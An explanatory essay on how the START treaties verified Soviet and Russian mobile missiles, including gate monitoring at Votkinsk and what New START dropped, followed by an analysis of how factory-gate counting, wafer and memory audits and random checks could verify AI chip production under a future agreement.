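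A display was therefore unlikely to catch a careful cheat by itself, but the area limits made cheating harder. The two launchers had no legal shelter in a restricted area, so they would have had to stand in the open or under nets on a small site that satellites could photograph often. They also could not go far, because the owner would have to explain any launcher that a satellite saw outside the deployment area.

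The extra launchers would also have had to leave every time a request came. If the United States had used its requests on seven of ten bases each year, this base would have faced about ten displays over the treaty's 15 years. If we assume that each hurried departure gave satellites a one in ten chance of catching the extra launchers, the chance of catching them at least once would have been about 65 percent. An owner could have avoided this problem only by keeping its extra launchers away from declared sites permanently.

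Inspections were harder than displays for the same owner to plan for. It knew at least 20 hours ahead that inspectors might choose a site, but not which one, so it had to clear extra launchers from every base they might visit, rather than only from the areas in a display request.

Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*, some of this uncertainty remained after the inspectors had named a base. The team leader chose which restricted area to inspect only after arriving at the base, by which time the launchers on the road were due back. Launchers in the other restricted areas had to stay where they were for another six hours, and the host had five hours to take the inspectors to an area within 100 km, so it could not move launchers between areas during the drive. The team could also inspect the maintenance facility, where the host might have hidden launchers from satellites.

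These inspections concentrated a whole base's launchers in a few small areas, where they were easier to attack. This may be why each side could carry out only one at a time.

Inspectors could read the numbers on missiles, which let them detect cheating that a display could not reveal. If one of nine launchers in the open carried an undeclared missile, a satellite photograph would look normal because satellites could not read the number on the canister. The owner could move the truck out of sight for a day, but the missile would still have the wrong number when it came back.

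### Exercises and crises

Missile crews have to practice leaving their bases in large numbers, and their governments might one day need them to do it for real. START had separate rules for the two cases:

| | Exercise dispersal | Operational dispersal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Training | Protecting the force in a crisis |
| Limits | Two in any two calendar years, up to 30 days each | None on number or length |
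| Where road-mobile launchers could go | Anywhere in their deployment areas | Beyond their deployment areas |
| What the owner could refuse | Displays, data inspections and warhead inspections at the bases taking part | All displays and inspections, and most notices |
| Where the launchers had to be at the end | In their restricted areas, unless the owner accounted for them | In their deployment areas, or relocating |
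| Extra checks afterward | Inspections at up to 40 percent of the bases that took part | Two extra displays within 30 days |

#### After an exercise

Exercises could suspend displays for at most 60 days in two years, or about 8 percent of the time. During those days, an owner could have mixed hidden launchers with legal ones in the forest, where nobody could inspect them. Inspections afterward addressed this risk once the legal launchers had to be back at their bases.

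The inspectors had to name the base within 48 hours of the notice that the exercise was over, or within four hours of landing if that came sooner. The host then had nine hours to take them there. A team of up to ten inspectors could therefore be at the base within 57 hours of the notice.

Inspectors had to add the launchers at the base to those that had not yet returned and compare the total with the declared number. If a base had 36 declared launchers, with 34 at the base and two broken down on the road, the total matched. If 35 were at the base and the owner reported two still out, the owner had one launcher too many. An owner could still leave an undeclared launcher in the forest and not report it, as it could during an ordinary inspection.

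The inspectors' chance of choosing a base with extra launchers depended partly on how many bases had taken part in the exercise. If five had, inspectors could visit two. If the owner had brought extra launchers back to one of the five, inspectors choosing at random would have a 40 percent chance of visiting it. If it had brought them back to two, the chance of visiting at least one would be 70 percent.

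START also made sure that the other side knew how many launchers a base had before an exercise started. No exercise could take place during the baseline inspections of 1995. Exercises from a new base had to wait until the other side had inspected it or let the deadline for inspecting it pass. An owner could not start an exercise at a base that inspectors had already chosen for a data or warhead inspection.

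Article XIII had no such rule for a display. On its wording, an owner that had just received a request could have announced an exercise and sent the launchers out before the roofs had to open. The owner would have given up a lot to avoid a photograph, since it would have used up one of its two exercises and exposed the base to inspection a few weeks later.

#### In a crisis

The two governments agreed to use operational dispersals rarely, and only when one of them thought a crisis made it necessary to protect its strategic forces. But each government decided for itself when its dispersal began and ended, and all its strategic weapons counted as part of it. The other government could suspend the same treaty provisions as the dispersing government without dispersing its own forces.

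The owner still had to give notice of missile test flights, because an unannounced launch during a crisis could look like an attack. If it stopped eliminating weapons, it could not later claim to have destroyed any while nobody was watching.

Inspections and displays resumed four days after the owner announced the end of the dispersal. The two extra displays did not count toward the seven a year and, according to FAS, were exempt from the limit of two per base. They raised the maximum share of the road-mobile force that displays could cover that year from 70 to 90 percent.

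However, these displays might not have shown much. Launchers had to be back in their restricted areas after an exercise, but after a crisis they only had to be somewhere in their deployment areas. Crews did not have to bring launchers in from the road for a display, so satellites could have photographed open roofs over empty shelters. An ordinary data inspection would have been more useful then, because launchers on the road had to return for it.

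A country could not suspend monitoring at the gates of its missile factories during a crisis. Even if every launcher in Russia had been out of sight, the American monitors at Votkinsk would still have had the right to count each new missile that left the plant.

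## Hidden production and the end of gate monitoring under New START

After they arrived, the monitors at Votkinsk counted every missile that came through one gate. They could not count missiles from an undeclared plant or missiles that had left the factory earlier. They did count legal spares, but the owner could still put a spare on a launcher in a crisis. START dealt with each of these gaps separately.

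### A second assembly plant

A government that wanted to build mobile missiles in secret would have needed first-stage motors, which are casings several meters long and full of solid fuel. Article IV of START, as published by the U.S. State Department, let a country keep these motors only at its declared missile factories and at the places where it made, stored or tested the motors.

The rules were stricter for a motor with its nozzle attached, because it was nearly a finished first stage. Such a motor was allowed only at a missile factory or a motor test site. Article V prohibited taking it out of the factory except as part of a complete missile or, for missiles shipped in pieces, a complete first stage. The only other exception was for exhibiting a first stage to the other side.

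A Soviet motor therefore had one legal route to a base. It left the motor plant without a nozzle, got one at Votkinsk or Pavlograd, and came out through the gate inside a missile. A motor with a nozzle found in a warehouse elsewhere was a violation, regardless of how many missiles the country had.

But inspectors had to see the motor, and START put no permanent monitors at the motor plants. A country could have sent bare motors to a secret workshop and fitted the nozzles there. Even at Votkinsk, a crated first stage was too short to require a search, and the yearly checks for such motors applied only to plants that made missiles with several warheads.

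START also let each side visit some other plants to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages there. The treaty misleadingly called these visits suspect-site inspections. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors could go only to facilities on an agreed list, and each side had just three on its list. A government could not add a site on the basis of suspicious satellite photos.

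The list was best suited to places like Pavlograd, which had built SS-24s and could presumably have done so again. According to DTRA, the plant was open only to suspect-site inspections after the American monitors left in May 1995. The two sides could also shorten the list, and a later agreement in the Department of Defense's catalog removed a facility called Bershet'.

A government could make at most six suspect-site inspections a year, two at each of the three listed facilities. Each one used up a data inspection, leaving one fewer for missile bases.

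If a listed plant secretly assembled missiles for four weeks a year and hid all traces afterward, an inspection on a random date would have a 1 in 13 chance of falling within those weeks. With two inspections a year, the chance of at least one falling within those weeks over ten years would be about 80 percent. The real chance of discovery would be lower, because the host had some warning of an inspection and could stop work.

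Inspectors could not visit a secret plant that was not on the list, so the other side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to find it. The other side could raise its suspicions in the treaty's commission, but Article XV gave it no right to enter. The location rules helped because a cheating government had to build or convert a site, supply it with motors and staff it without using its declared factories. The Congressional Research Service says this concealment adds to the cost of a violation and can leave a government less confident that the hidden weapons will work.

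### Missiles made before the monitors came

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-25 in the mid-1980s, and the first American monitors reached Votkinsk in July 1988. For the years in between, the United States had only estimates. According to the Congressional Research Service, satellites could not watch the factories all the time, and the plants were so busy that analysts had trouble telling which vehicles carried missiles.

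The ledger could not reveal a missile that the owner had left out of its first declaration. If, for example, Votkinsk shipped 150 SS-25s before July 1988 and the American estimate could have been off by 10 percent, the Soviet Union could have left 15 of them out of its declaration without contradicting the estimate.

The gap was wider at Pavlograd, where foreign monitors probably never counted a new SS-24. The United States therefore had the least direct knowledge of this missile, even though it was the one that worried it most. A 10 percent error on an assumed 90 missiles would be nine missiles, but at ten warheads each they would carry 90, six times as many as the 15 missing SS-25s.

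START's inspections made hidden missiles harder to use, but the missiles' aging did more to ease concern about them. An SS-25 built before July 1988 was more than 21 years old when START expired in December 2009. The Congressional Research Service argued in 2011 that any missiles hidden before START took effect would by then be aging and probably badly maintained.

It also pointed out that the United States had counted and monitored Russia's missiles for 15 years and was far less worried about hidden ones. This argument is weaker, because those counts covered declared missiles and gave little information about undeclared ones. The age of any hidden missiles was a better reason for confidence, as long as Russia had no secret plant to replace them.

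### Spare missiles and launchers

START allowed spare missiles but limited how quickly an owner could use them. It allowed up to 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers, of which no more than 125 could be for rail launchers. It also allowed up to 110 spare mobile launchers, including up to 18 for rail.

The launcher limit mattered more for a sudden breakout. If the Soviet Union had held the full 125 rail-mobile SS-24s as spares, they could have carried 1,250 warheads, more than the treaty allowed on all deployed mobile missiles. But it would have had only 18 spare launchers for them. With 18 ten-warhead missiles on trains and 92 single-warhead missiles on trucks, the legal spares could have added at most:

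**18 × 10 + 92 × 1 = 272 warheads**

That is about a quarter of the mobile limit of 1,100. The true figure would have been lower, because the 110 also included training launchers.

The other spares could have served as reloads for launchers that had already fired. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts feared that the Soviet Union could reload its mobile launchers in a war because the United States could not find and destroy them. Article V banned rapid reload and systems for it, but a crew could have rehearsed reloading under cover.

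The rules that kept most spares far from the bases were easier to check by satellite and inspection. A base could keep a few spares in its maintenance facility, but only apart from any spare launchers there. Test ranges could hold at most 35 missiles of all kinds in total, and at most 25 after seven years. The treaty also limited each side to 50 storage and repair facilities for missiles, which gave the other side fewer places to watch.

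To check the limit of 250 spare mobile missiles, a government also needed to know how many mobile missiles existed in total, so that it could subtract the deployed ones. The count at the factory gate was the best independent source for that total, though it could not correct a false initial declaration.

### What New START kept and dropped

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, four months after the monitors left Votkinsk. The treaty took effect in February 2011. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It had no separate limit on mobile missiles.

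The treaty's opponents considered its verification much weaker than START's. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010), written by a working group that the think tank had set up to inform the Senate, listed what had gone. The Congressional Research Service's comparison is more favorable to the treaty but agrees on most of the facts:

| | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| New mobile missiles | Monitors counted them at the gate | The owner gave notice before they left |
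| Spare mobile missiles | No more than 250 | No limit |
| Spare mobile launchers | No more than 110 | No separate limit, but they counted toward the 800 |
| Home areas for road-mobile launchers | At most 5 square km and ten launchers each | No such limits |
| Open displays | Seven requests a year | None |
| Exercise dispersals | Notices, and inspections afterward | Neither |
| Covert assembly | Inspections at listed plants | None |
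| Destruction of mobile missiles | Inspectors watched | Inspectors saw the remains of at least half, in two visits a year |

Russia's chief of the general staff, Nikolai Makarov, said that yearly inspections would fall from at least 28 to 18. That still left many inspections. The Congressional Research Service reported that in the treaty's first 11 months, the Americans carried out 16 inspections in Russia and the Russians carried out 17 in the United States. The two sides also exchanged more than 1,700 notices. Inspectors could still read missiles' identifiers, which New START required on more types of weapon than START had.

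New START kept START's exception allowing cover at missile bases and in deployment areas, so a country could still hide launchers in their shelters. But the other side could no longer ask it to open the roofs.

The treaty also made mobile missiles harder to account for, because foreign inspectors no longer watched new missiles leave the factory or crews destroy old ones. The Heritage Foundation warned that Russia could show the same debris twice. The identifier on each first stage would have made this harder if it was still legible in the debris, but the Heritage Foundation did not discuss that.

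### The case for giving up the gate

Linton Brooks, who led the American delegation at the end of the START talks and helped negotiate the limit on spare missiles, thought that the feared stock of spares had not proved a real worry. His evidence shows that Russia did not build up a worrying stock while the limit was in force and Americans were watching the gate, but Russia might have acted differently without those constraints.

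Production figures support him better. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Soviet Union built dozens of new missiles a year in the 1980s, whereas by about 2010 Russia was adding only six or seven. At seven a year, Russia would have needed almost 36 years to build 250 spares, even if it deployed none of the new missiles. A secret increase large enough to matter would have required more motors, workers and trains, which satellites might have detected. But this argument depended on production staying low, and New START did not limit production.

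Defenders of the treaty also pointed out that the Bush administration's 2008 proposal for replacing START did not include monitoring at Votkinsk. President George W. Bush wanted to build on the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed warheads but had no verification rules of its own, and add an annex that kept some of START's measures. His proposal weakens the charge that Obama gave away something any Republican president would have kept.

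It is weaker evidence that gate monitoring was unnecessary, because the Bush administration was less worried than its critics about Russian cheating. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate in 2002 that neither country had an interest in evading the Moscow Treaty, since it only put into writing cuts both had already announced.

Russia complained that the monitoring was one-sided. The United States never deployed its Peacekeeper as a mobile missile, but had classified it as one during the START talks, partly so that the Soviets would accept monitors at their own plants. After Russia's right to watch the Peacekeeper plant lapsed in 2001, only Russia still had foreign monitors at one of its factories.

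Monitoring only Russia made sense for verification, whether or not it was fair, because only Russia was making mobile missiles. But Russia had to agree to any new treaty, and the Americans would have had to offer something in return for keeping the post. The post had already closed when the two governments signed New START, so the Americans would have been asking Russia to let monitors back in.

The Obama administration argued that its substitutes were good enough. Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, acknowledged that the United States no longer had the same oversight of Votkinsk, but said that other measures, together with what it had learned under START, would give it everything it needed.

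Another, simpler reason to drop gate monitoring was that New START did not limit spare missiles. START had counted new missiles partly to check such a limit, but New START restricted deployed missiles and launchers instead. The Congressional Research Service stresses that a treaty's monitoring should fit its limits, and that information may be useful to intelligence agencies without being needed to check compliance. On that view, the United States lost intelligence when gate monitoring ended, but the loss did not by itself make the treaty unverifiable. Critics could reply that the negotiators should have kept the limit on spares.

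### The case against

Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, made that objection within weeks of the signing. Ford (2010), in *Does "New START" Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs?*, pointed out that the treaty limited launchers and deployed missiles but did not limit stored missiles or count the warheads on them. Russia could therefore legally keep any number of armed reloads for its mobile launchers. He noted that earlier arms control agreements had recognized that a mobile launcher could be reloaded in less than four hours.

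He was right about the missing limit, as the Congressional Research Service's comparison confirms. But the owner still had to list every stored missile's identifier and location, and inspectors could read those identifiers at storage sites. If Russia followed the rules, the United States would have seen a stock of reloads growing and had time to respond. With production at six or seven missiles a year, the stock would also have grown slowly.

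That answer works only if the list was complete. With nobody counting missiles at the gate, Russia could in principle have left a new missile off the list and given it a copy of another missile's number.

Suppose Russia had reported seven new missiles a year and secretly shipped an eighth. After ten years it would have had ten hidden missiles. The Heritage Foundation quotes a Russian claim that the new RS-24 could carry up to ten warheads, so the hidden missiles could have carried up to 100. That is about 6 percent of New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, but less than 2 percent of START's limit of 6,000.

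This supports the Heritage Foundation's general point that cheating matters more as legal forces shrink, which would call for stronger verification. Even so, a few hidden missiles would probably not have changed the balance between two forces of that size, and each would have needed a launcher, a crew and a place to hide.

Ford also worried that New START might not limit missile launchers carried on trains. Its protocol defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism on a self-propelled vehicle, and a railcar needs a locomotive. He acknowledged that the treaty's main article, read by itself, could be taken to cover rail launchers because it limited ICBM launchers in general. That seems the better reading, and Ford invited readers to correct him. Russia had already given up its SS-24 trains, so the loose drafting posed no immediate danger.

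The Heritage Foundation's best evidence was Russia's record under START. It quoted a 2005 State Department report which found that Russia had:

- kept SS-25 launchers outside their restricted areas for long periods
- prevented inspectors from measuring the canisters of some SS-24s
- moved new road-mobile launchers to an undeclared "break-in" area more than 60 miles from their factory without reporting that they had left

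The Heritage Foundation argued that the United States would probably miss a case like the break-in area under New START, partly because it no longer had monitors at the gate. But START's monitors counted missiles, not launchers, so the United States must have learned about these launchers in some other way. START's limits on where launchers could be probably helped, because a launcher parked far from any declared area was easier to recognize as a violation. This example is therefore better evidence for the value of those limits than for the value of gate monitoring.

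The SS-25s outside their restricted areas are a more serious problem for the treaty's defenders, because they showed that Russia could operate mobile missiles for long periods from places that did not look like their usual bases. Russia eventually agreed to let inspectors into the site. But a hidden force would have had a harder time, because these missiles were on the declared list and could legally go to repair shops. None of the listed violations involved an undeclared missile, which the gate and the identifiers were mainly meant to catch.

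The Heritage Foundation's older example was the SS-16, a mobile missile that the Reagan administration suspected the Soviet Union of deploying secretly. In 1984 it reported that American satellites and other remote monitoring had not settled the question, and the Soviet Union had not yet opened its missile sites to inspectors. New START provided for inspections and a detailed database, but neither gave the United States access to an undeclared base. To find one, the United States would still have had to rely on the kind of monitoring that had left the SS-16 question open.

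Critics also regretted losing suspect-site inspections, but that loss was small because the list of facilities had been short. Losing the displays and the post-dispersal inspections was more serious, especially in combination. Without them, an extra launcher could mix with legal ones during an exercise, and afterward only an ordinary inspection could catch it at the base.

### Suspension and expiry

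The argument that the United States already knew Russia's missile force well weakened over time. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the START data would stay useful as long as the two sides kept the same weapons in service. But Votkinsk was already making newer missiles, the SS-27 and the RS-24, when the monitors left. As new missiles replaced old ones, the share of the force that Americans had counted at the gate shrank.

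Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty for five years, the longest extension it allowed. On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits and continue to report missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it stopped the data exchanges and would not allow inspections. The United States then withheld its own data and notices.

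Russia could have ended gate monitoring in the same way. START's rule against suspending it in a crisis would not have helped against a government that had stopped following the treaty. Still, a count at the gate keeps some value after the monitors leave. If Americans had stayed at Votkinsk until February 2023, they would have had a record of every mobile missile that had left the plant in the previous 34 years. They would have been unable to track new production after that, but they would have known the size of the existing force much better than they did.

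New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia had already stopped the inspections, data exchanges and production notices, and after that date the treaty no longer required them. By then, the newest missile that an American monitor had counted at Votkinsk was 16 years old. To estimate how many missiles the plant has made since, the United States must rely mainly on satellites and other intelligence, as it did before July 1988.

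## Counting AI chips as they leave the factory

START counted mobile missiles at the gates of the few plants that assembled them. Some researchers have suggested doing the same for AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models.

Training a large model takes thousands of such chips, running together for weeks or months. Google used about 6,000 over two months to train PaLM, a language model it published in 2022, and developers have since used far more. Algorithms and data also drive progress in AI, but chips are easier to track because they are physical objects and only a few plants can make the best ones. A government that knew how many chips a rival had could estimate how much training the rival could do.

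*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gave an early and detailed account of how such a count could work. Mauricio Baker did most of the research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team. He reviewed how governments had verified nuclear agreements and concluded that, after substantial preparation, an agreement on large-scale AI training would mostly face problems that nuclear inspectors had already managed. One appendix describes a full system for tracking chips, including permanent monitors at the gates of chip plants. Baker wrote that he included it only to show that the nuclear methods could be adapted, not as a policy suggestion.

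### No agreement requires a count

As of late November 2026, no international agreement requires anyone to count AI chips at the factory. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but their talks have produced no commitment on chip production.

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. China also listed a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

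Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

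Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the US and Chinese governments might set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive rules for AI. Counting chips would go much further than an incident notification system. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Six American companies have signed a separate accord with the White House. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* reports that they must hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and set minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027. The reported terms concern how AI models behave and do not include a count of chips.

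The United States restricts chip sales through export rules that it sets alone. The latest, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a plant that makes or packages certain advanced chips must presume that they are restricted data-center chips. The new rule gives the plant fewer ways to show otherwise when the chip's designer does not have approved or authorized status. The plant therefore has to check its customers, but the rule does not cap its output or let foreign monitors check what it reports.

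### From wafer to server

An AI chip goes through four main steps before a data center can use it:

1. **Wafer fabrication.** A plant called a fab prints circuits onto a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. This takes months. Each wafer holds dozens of copies of a large AI chip, called dies.
2. **Advanced packaging.** A plant cuts the wafer into dies and mounts the good ones next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory built in layers. The finished package is what people usually mean by an AI chip.
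3. **Server assembly.** A manufacturer mounts the packages on boards, often eight to a server, and adds power supplies, cooling and network connections.
4. **Shipment.** The servers go to data centers, either directly or through distributors.

TSMC of Taiwan, the leading producer at the first step, makes Nvidia's most advanced AI chips. Samsung of South Korea, Intel of the United States and SMIC of China also run advanced fabs. Using company figures from about 2020 to 2022, Baker found that each of the four reported fewer than 20 modern plants, or at most 76 in total, many of which make other kinds of chips. Even if all 76 needed a START-sized team of 30 monitors, the total would be 2,280 people.

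Chip companies generally report revenue rather than the number of AI chips they make, so outsiders have to estimate yearly output. In one calculation, Baker assumed 2.5 billion usable chips worldwide, deliberately setting the figure far above actual production. START avoided this uncertainty by requiring each government to declare its missiles.

| Step | Where | What monitors could count | Main problem |
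|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | A few companies, chiefly in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China | Wafers started and finished | The same fab makes many other products, and not every die works |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, other chipmakers and packaging contractors | Finished packages that pass testing | Packages are small and easy to carry out |
| Server assembly | Many manufacturers in several countries | Servers and the chips in them | There are too many plants, and chips can be sold without servers |
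| Shipment | Airports, ports and warehouses | Declared loads | Monitors see only what the shipper declares |

The best place for a gate is probably the packaging plant. The plant combines the dies with memory, so monitors could compare what goes in with what comes out. It also tests each finished package, so it knows how many working chips it has made. At the fab, nobody knows exactly how many dies will work. After packaging, the chips spread out to many companies.

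A packaging plant is probably easier to build and hide than a leading fab, because it doesn't need the most advanced equipment for printing circuits. Monitors at packaging plants would therefore still need to know how many wafers had left the fabs.

### Why the missile gate would fail

START's monitors could let most trucks leave a Soviet plant without a search because the trucks were too short to hold a missile. An AI chip fits in a pocket, so monitors couldn't rule out chips on a vehicle by measuring or weighing it.

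A DGX H100, Nvidia's server with eight H100 chips, weighs about 170 kg packed, according to Nvidia's specifications. A truck carrying 20 tonnes could hold 117 of these servers, or 936 chips. Most of the weight is metal, fans and power supplies. The same truck could hold 20,000 chips if it carried only finished chip packages, even allowing a generous 1 kg for each chip with its tray and padding.

How much that matters depends on how many chips would make a serious violation. Baker assumed between 10,000 and 100,000, used for a year. At the lower figure, a cheating owner would need eleven trucks of servers or half a truck of packages. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes a new American rule with a much lower threshold. A data center anywhere needs a license if it provides certain foreign companies with more computing power than about 750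 H100 chips, which is less than one truck of servers would provide.

Monitors would have to open every vehicle, check its boxes and compare their contents with the declaration. If they searched a random one in ten trucks, an owner who needed only one truck to smuggle out chips would have a 90 percent chance of succeeding. The low size threshold at the Magna plant in Utah already subjected many ordinary deliveries to checks, and a chip plant would have no size threshold.

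Monitors would also need to check workers going home, which START's monitors did not have to do. If 100 employees at a packaging plant each took out one chip a day, they would remove 10,000 in 100 working days. Companies already have good reason to prevent this kind of theft, but a government that wanted to cheat could order them to allow it.

Monitors would also have to watch what enters the plant. Baker's system includes gate monitoring at fabs for chips leaving and for chipmaking machines or their components entering. Hiding a second production line would be easier at a chip plant, where the output could leave in small boxes, than at a missile plant, where monitors counted every missile at the exit.

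### Auditing wafers and yields

A count could begin with the wafers instead of the exits. For a round wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *A*, a standard approximation for the number of whole dies is:

**Dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)**

The second term allows for dies lost at the wafer's edge. Nvidia gives the H100's die area as 814 square millimeters, so a 300 mm wafer has room for about 63. If the yield (the share of dies that work) is 70 percent, the fab gets about 44 good dies from each wafer and would need about 227 wafers for 10,000 chips. Fabs move wafers in sealed carriers that hold 25 each, so ten carriers would be enough.

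Counting wafers is much easier than counting chips, but a false yield figure could hide many chips. Suppose a fab finishes 100,000 wafers of this chip in a year, with room for 6.3 million dies. If the owner declares a yield of 70 percent when the true figure is 75 percent, it can hide 315,000 good dies, more than 30 times the lower end of Baker's range. To limit the number hidden to 10,000, inspectors would need to know the yield to within about 0.16 percentage points. A fab's yield can easily vary by more than that as engineers change the process.

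Inspectors would not need to estimate the yield if they accounted for every die. The owner would have to present each die as either a finished chip or a reject, and destroy the rejects while inspectors watched. An owner that passed off a good die as a reject would lose the chip. Similarly, under START, a mobile missile generally stayed in the count until inspectors saw its owner destroy it.

The owner could try to pass off blank pieces of silicon as rejected dies and keep the good dies, so inspectors would have to examine a sample of the rejects. Some imperfect dies work with part of the circuit switched off, and companies sell them as slower chips. The agreement would have to specify which of these to count.

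A fab could also report AI chip wafers as phone chip wafers. Baker suggests installing instruments on the chipmaking machines, or on their power supply, to measure production without relying on the owner's records. Inspectors would need to know what was on the wafers as well as how many were made. One way to find out might be to record which reticle (the master pattern for a layer of circuits) a machine uses for each wafer. Inspectors could identify reticles by serial number without seeing the design, though they would need some way to confirm that each number belonged to the declared product.

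As another check, Baker proposes monitoring a fab's purchases of chipmaking materials. A fab that bought enough for 120,000 wafers but reported 100,000 would have to explain the difference. The owner could blame waste or stockpiling, but would have to keep its story consistent over the years.

### Counting packages and memory

The most direct method at the packaging plant is to count chips as they come off the final test machines. Monitors could then seal the boxes and check the seals at the gate. They would still have to search other loads, but they could compare the number of packages with the number of good dies that had arrived.

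Memory gives a separate estimate. An H100 has five working stacks of HBM, so 10,000 of them need 50,000 stacks. Three companies have supplied nearly all of the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The American export rules already list HBM as a controlled item. If those companies reported their deliveries, monitors could compare the number of stacks that a packaging plant received with the number in its finished chips:

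**Stacks delivered = stacks in finished chips + stacks scrapped + change in stocks**

This equation works only if the plant honestly reports the type of chip. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has six stacks. Suppose a plant receives 600,000 stacks and declares 100,000 six-stack chips, but makes 120,000 five-stack chips. The memory count balances, yet the plant has 20,000 undeclared chips. Counting dies would expose this, because the plant would have used 20,000 more than it declared.

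Some AI chips use no HBM, so a country with enough skill in chip design could get around a check on memory, though it would probably train large models more slowly or less efficiently. Chinese companies are also trying to make their own HBM, which would add suppliers that an agreement might not cover.

A count of packages would still not measure computing power, because 10,000 new chips can do the work of a larger number of old ones. START dealt with a similar problem by counting each type of missile as carrying an agreed number of warheads. The American export rules rate chips by speed, using a measure called "total processing performance", or TPP. The license threshold is 12 million TPP, which The Vanguard USA equates to 750 H100s or H200s, so each of those chips counts for about 16,000 TPP. A treaty could list an agreed TPP for each type of chip, but the two sides would have to update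 that list much more often than START's list of missiles.

### Baker's layers of checks

Baker does not rely on the gate alone. He identifies several ways for a state to get uncounted chips and proposes several checks on each:

- **Reporting too few chips from declared machines.** Instruments on the machines, checks on purchases and monitoring at the gate could reveal the extra output.
- **Hiding extra machines at a declared fab.** Inspectors could look for undeclared machines and compare the building with its declared floor plan to find secret rooms.
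- **Building a secret fab.** Satellites could look for construction, and suppliers could report their sales. Inspectors could then visit a suspicious site, even if the state had not declared it.
- **Diverting chips after production.** Inspectors could check whether a random sample of declared chips was still where the owner said it was.

He counts at least five layers of defense against large numbers of chips being kept in undeclared places, and thinks some combinations could detect a violation at least 90 percent of the time. That figure is his judgment, based partly on how similar methods worked for missiles and nuclear material, not on a trial at a chip plant.

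The layers would also catch fewer violations if they could fail together. If five independent checks each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, all five would miss it about 3 percent of the time. If a government could defeat three of them at once by controlling the plant, the other two would miss it 25 percent of the time. Cameras, machine instruments and gate records could all be vulnerable in this way if they were at the same site. Reports from suppliers in other countries would be harder for the government to falsify.

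The random checks have a different limit. Baker gives a formula for the number of chips that inspectors would have to examine each year:

**n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M / N)**

Here *p* is the chance of detection, *M* is the number of chips in a violation and *N* is the total number of chips. To have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation of 10,000 chips among Baker's 2.5 billion, inspectors would need to examine about 580,000 chips a year. For a violation of 100,000, they would need to examine about 58,000. If there were only 10 million chips in total, examining about 2,300 would give them the same chance of catching a violation of 10,000.

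These calculations apply only to declared chips. As with START's database, a chip its owner never declared would not be on the list inspectors sample from. Checks at data centers therefore cannot replace an accurate count at the plant.

Baker estimates that interrupting data centers for inspections would cost about 0.006 percent of world output, compared with about 0.002 percent for the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He calls these extremely rough approximations. He also assumes that monitors could measure a fab's production without interrupting it, and says the cost could otherwise be much higher. This assumption most needs testing before anyone builds a gate, because fabs are expensive to run and normally operate around the clock.

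Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, are less optimistic about verification in general. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they argue that arms control is not ready for military AI. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, but nobody has a comparable method for detecting a harmful AI system before it does damage.

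Chips can be counted and measured, which answers part of that objection. But a count would not show what their owner was using them for. It would be enough to check a limit on the total number of chips, while a rule against training a dangerous model would also require some way to observe the training.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness without setting limits. An exchange of chip production figures could serve as one. It would also fit Baker's advice to start with a limited system that governments could strengthen later, as the United States and the Soviet Union did by trying on-site inspections under the INF Treaty before START.

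Another approach would not use inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states would deter a rival from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. A government would still need to estimate its rival's computing power, and would probably have to rely on intelligence agencies to do so. A bad estimate could lead it to attack a project that posed no danger or miss one that did.

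### Trade secrets and the host state

The Votkinsk plant belonged to a government that had signed the treaty and could order the plant to cooperate. Private companies own most advanced chip plants, and an audit of their wafers would require data on yields and customer orders that would be valuable to competitors.

START protected Soviet secrets partly by letting the escort choose how monitors checked a vehicle. That would work less well for chips, because measuring the outside of a truck can't rule out that it carries them. The protection would have to come from limits on what monitors recorded and who could see it. For example, they could keep detailed records at the plant and report only whether their count matched the declared number of chips, within an agreed margin.

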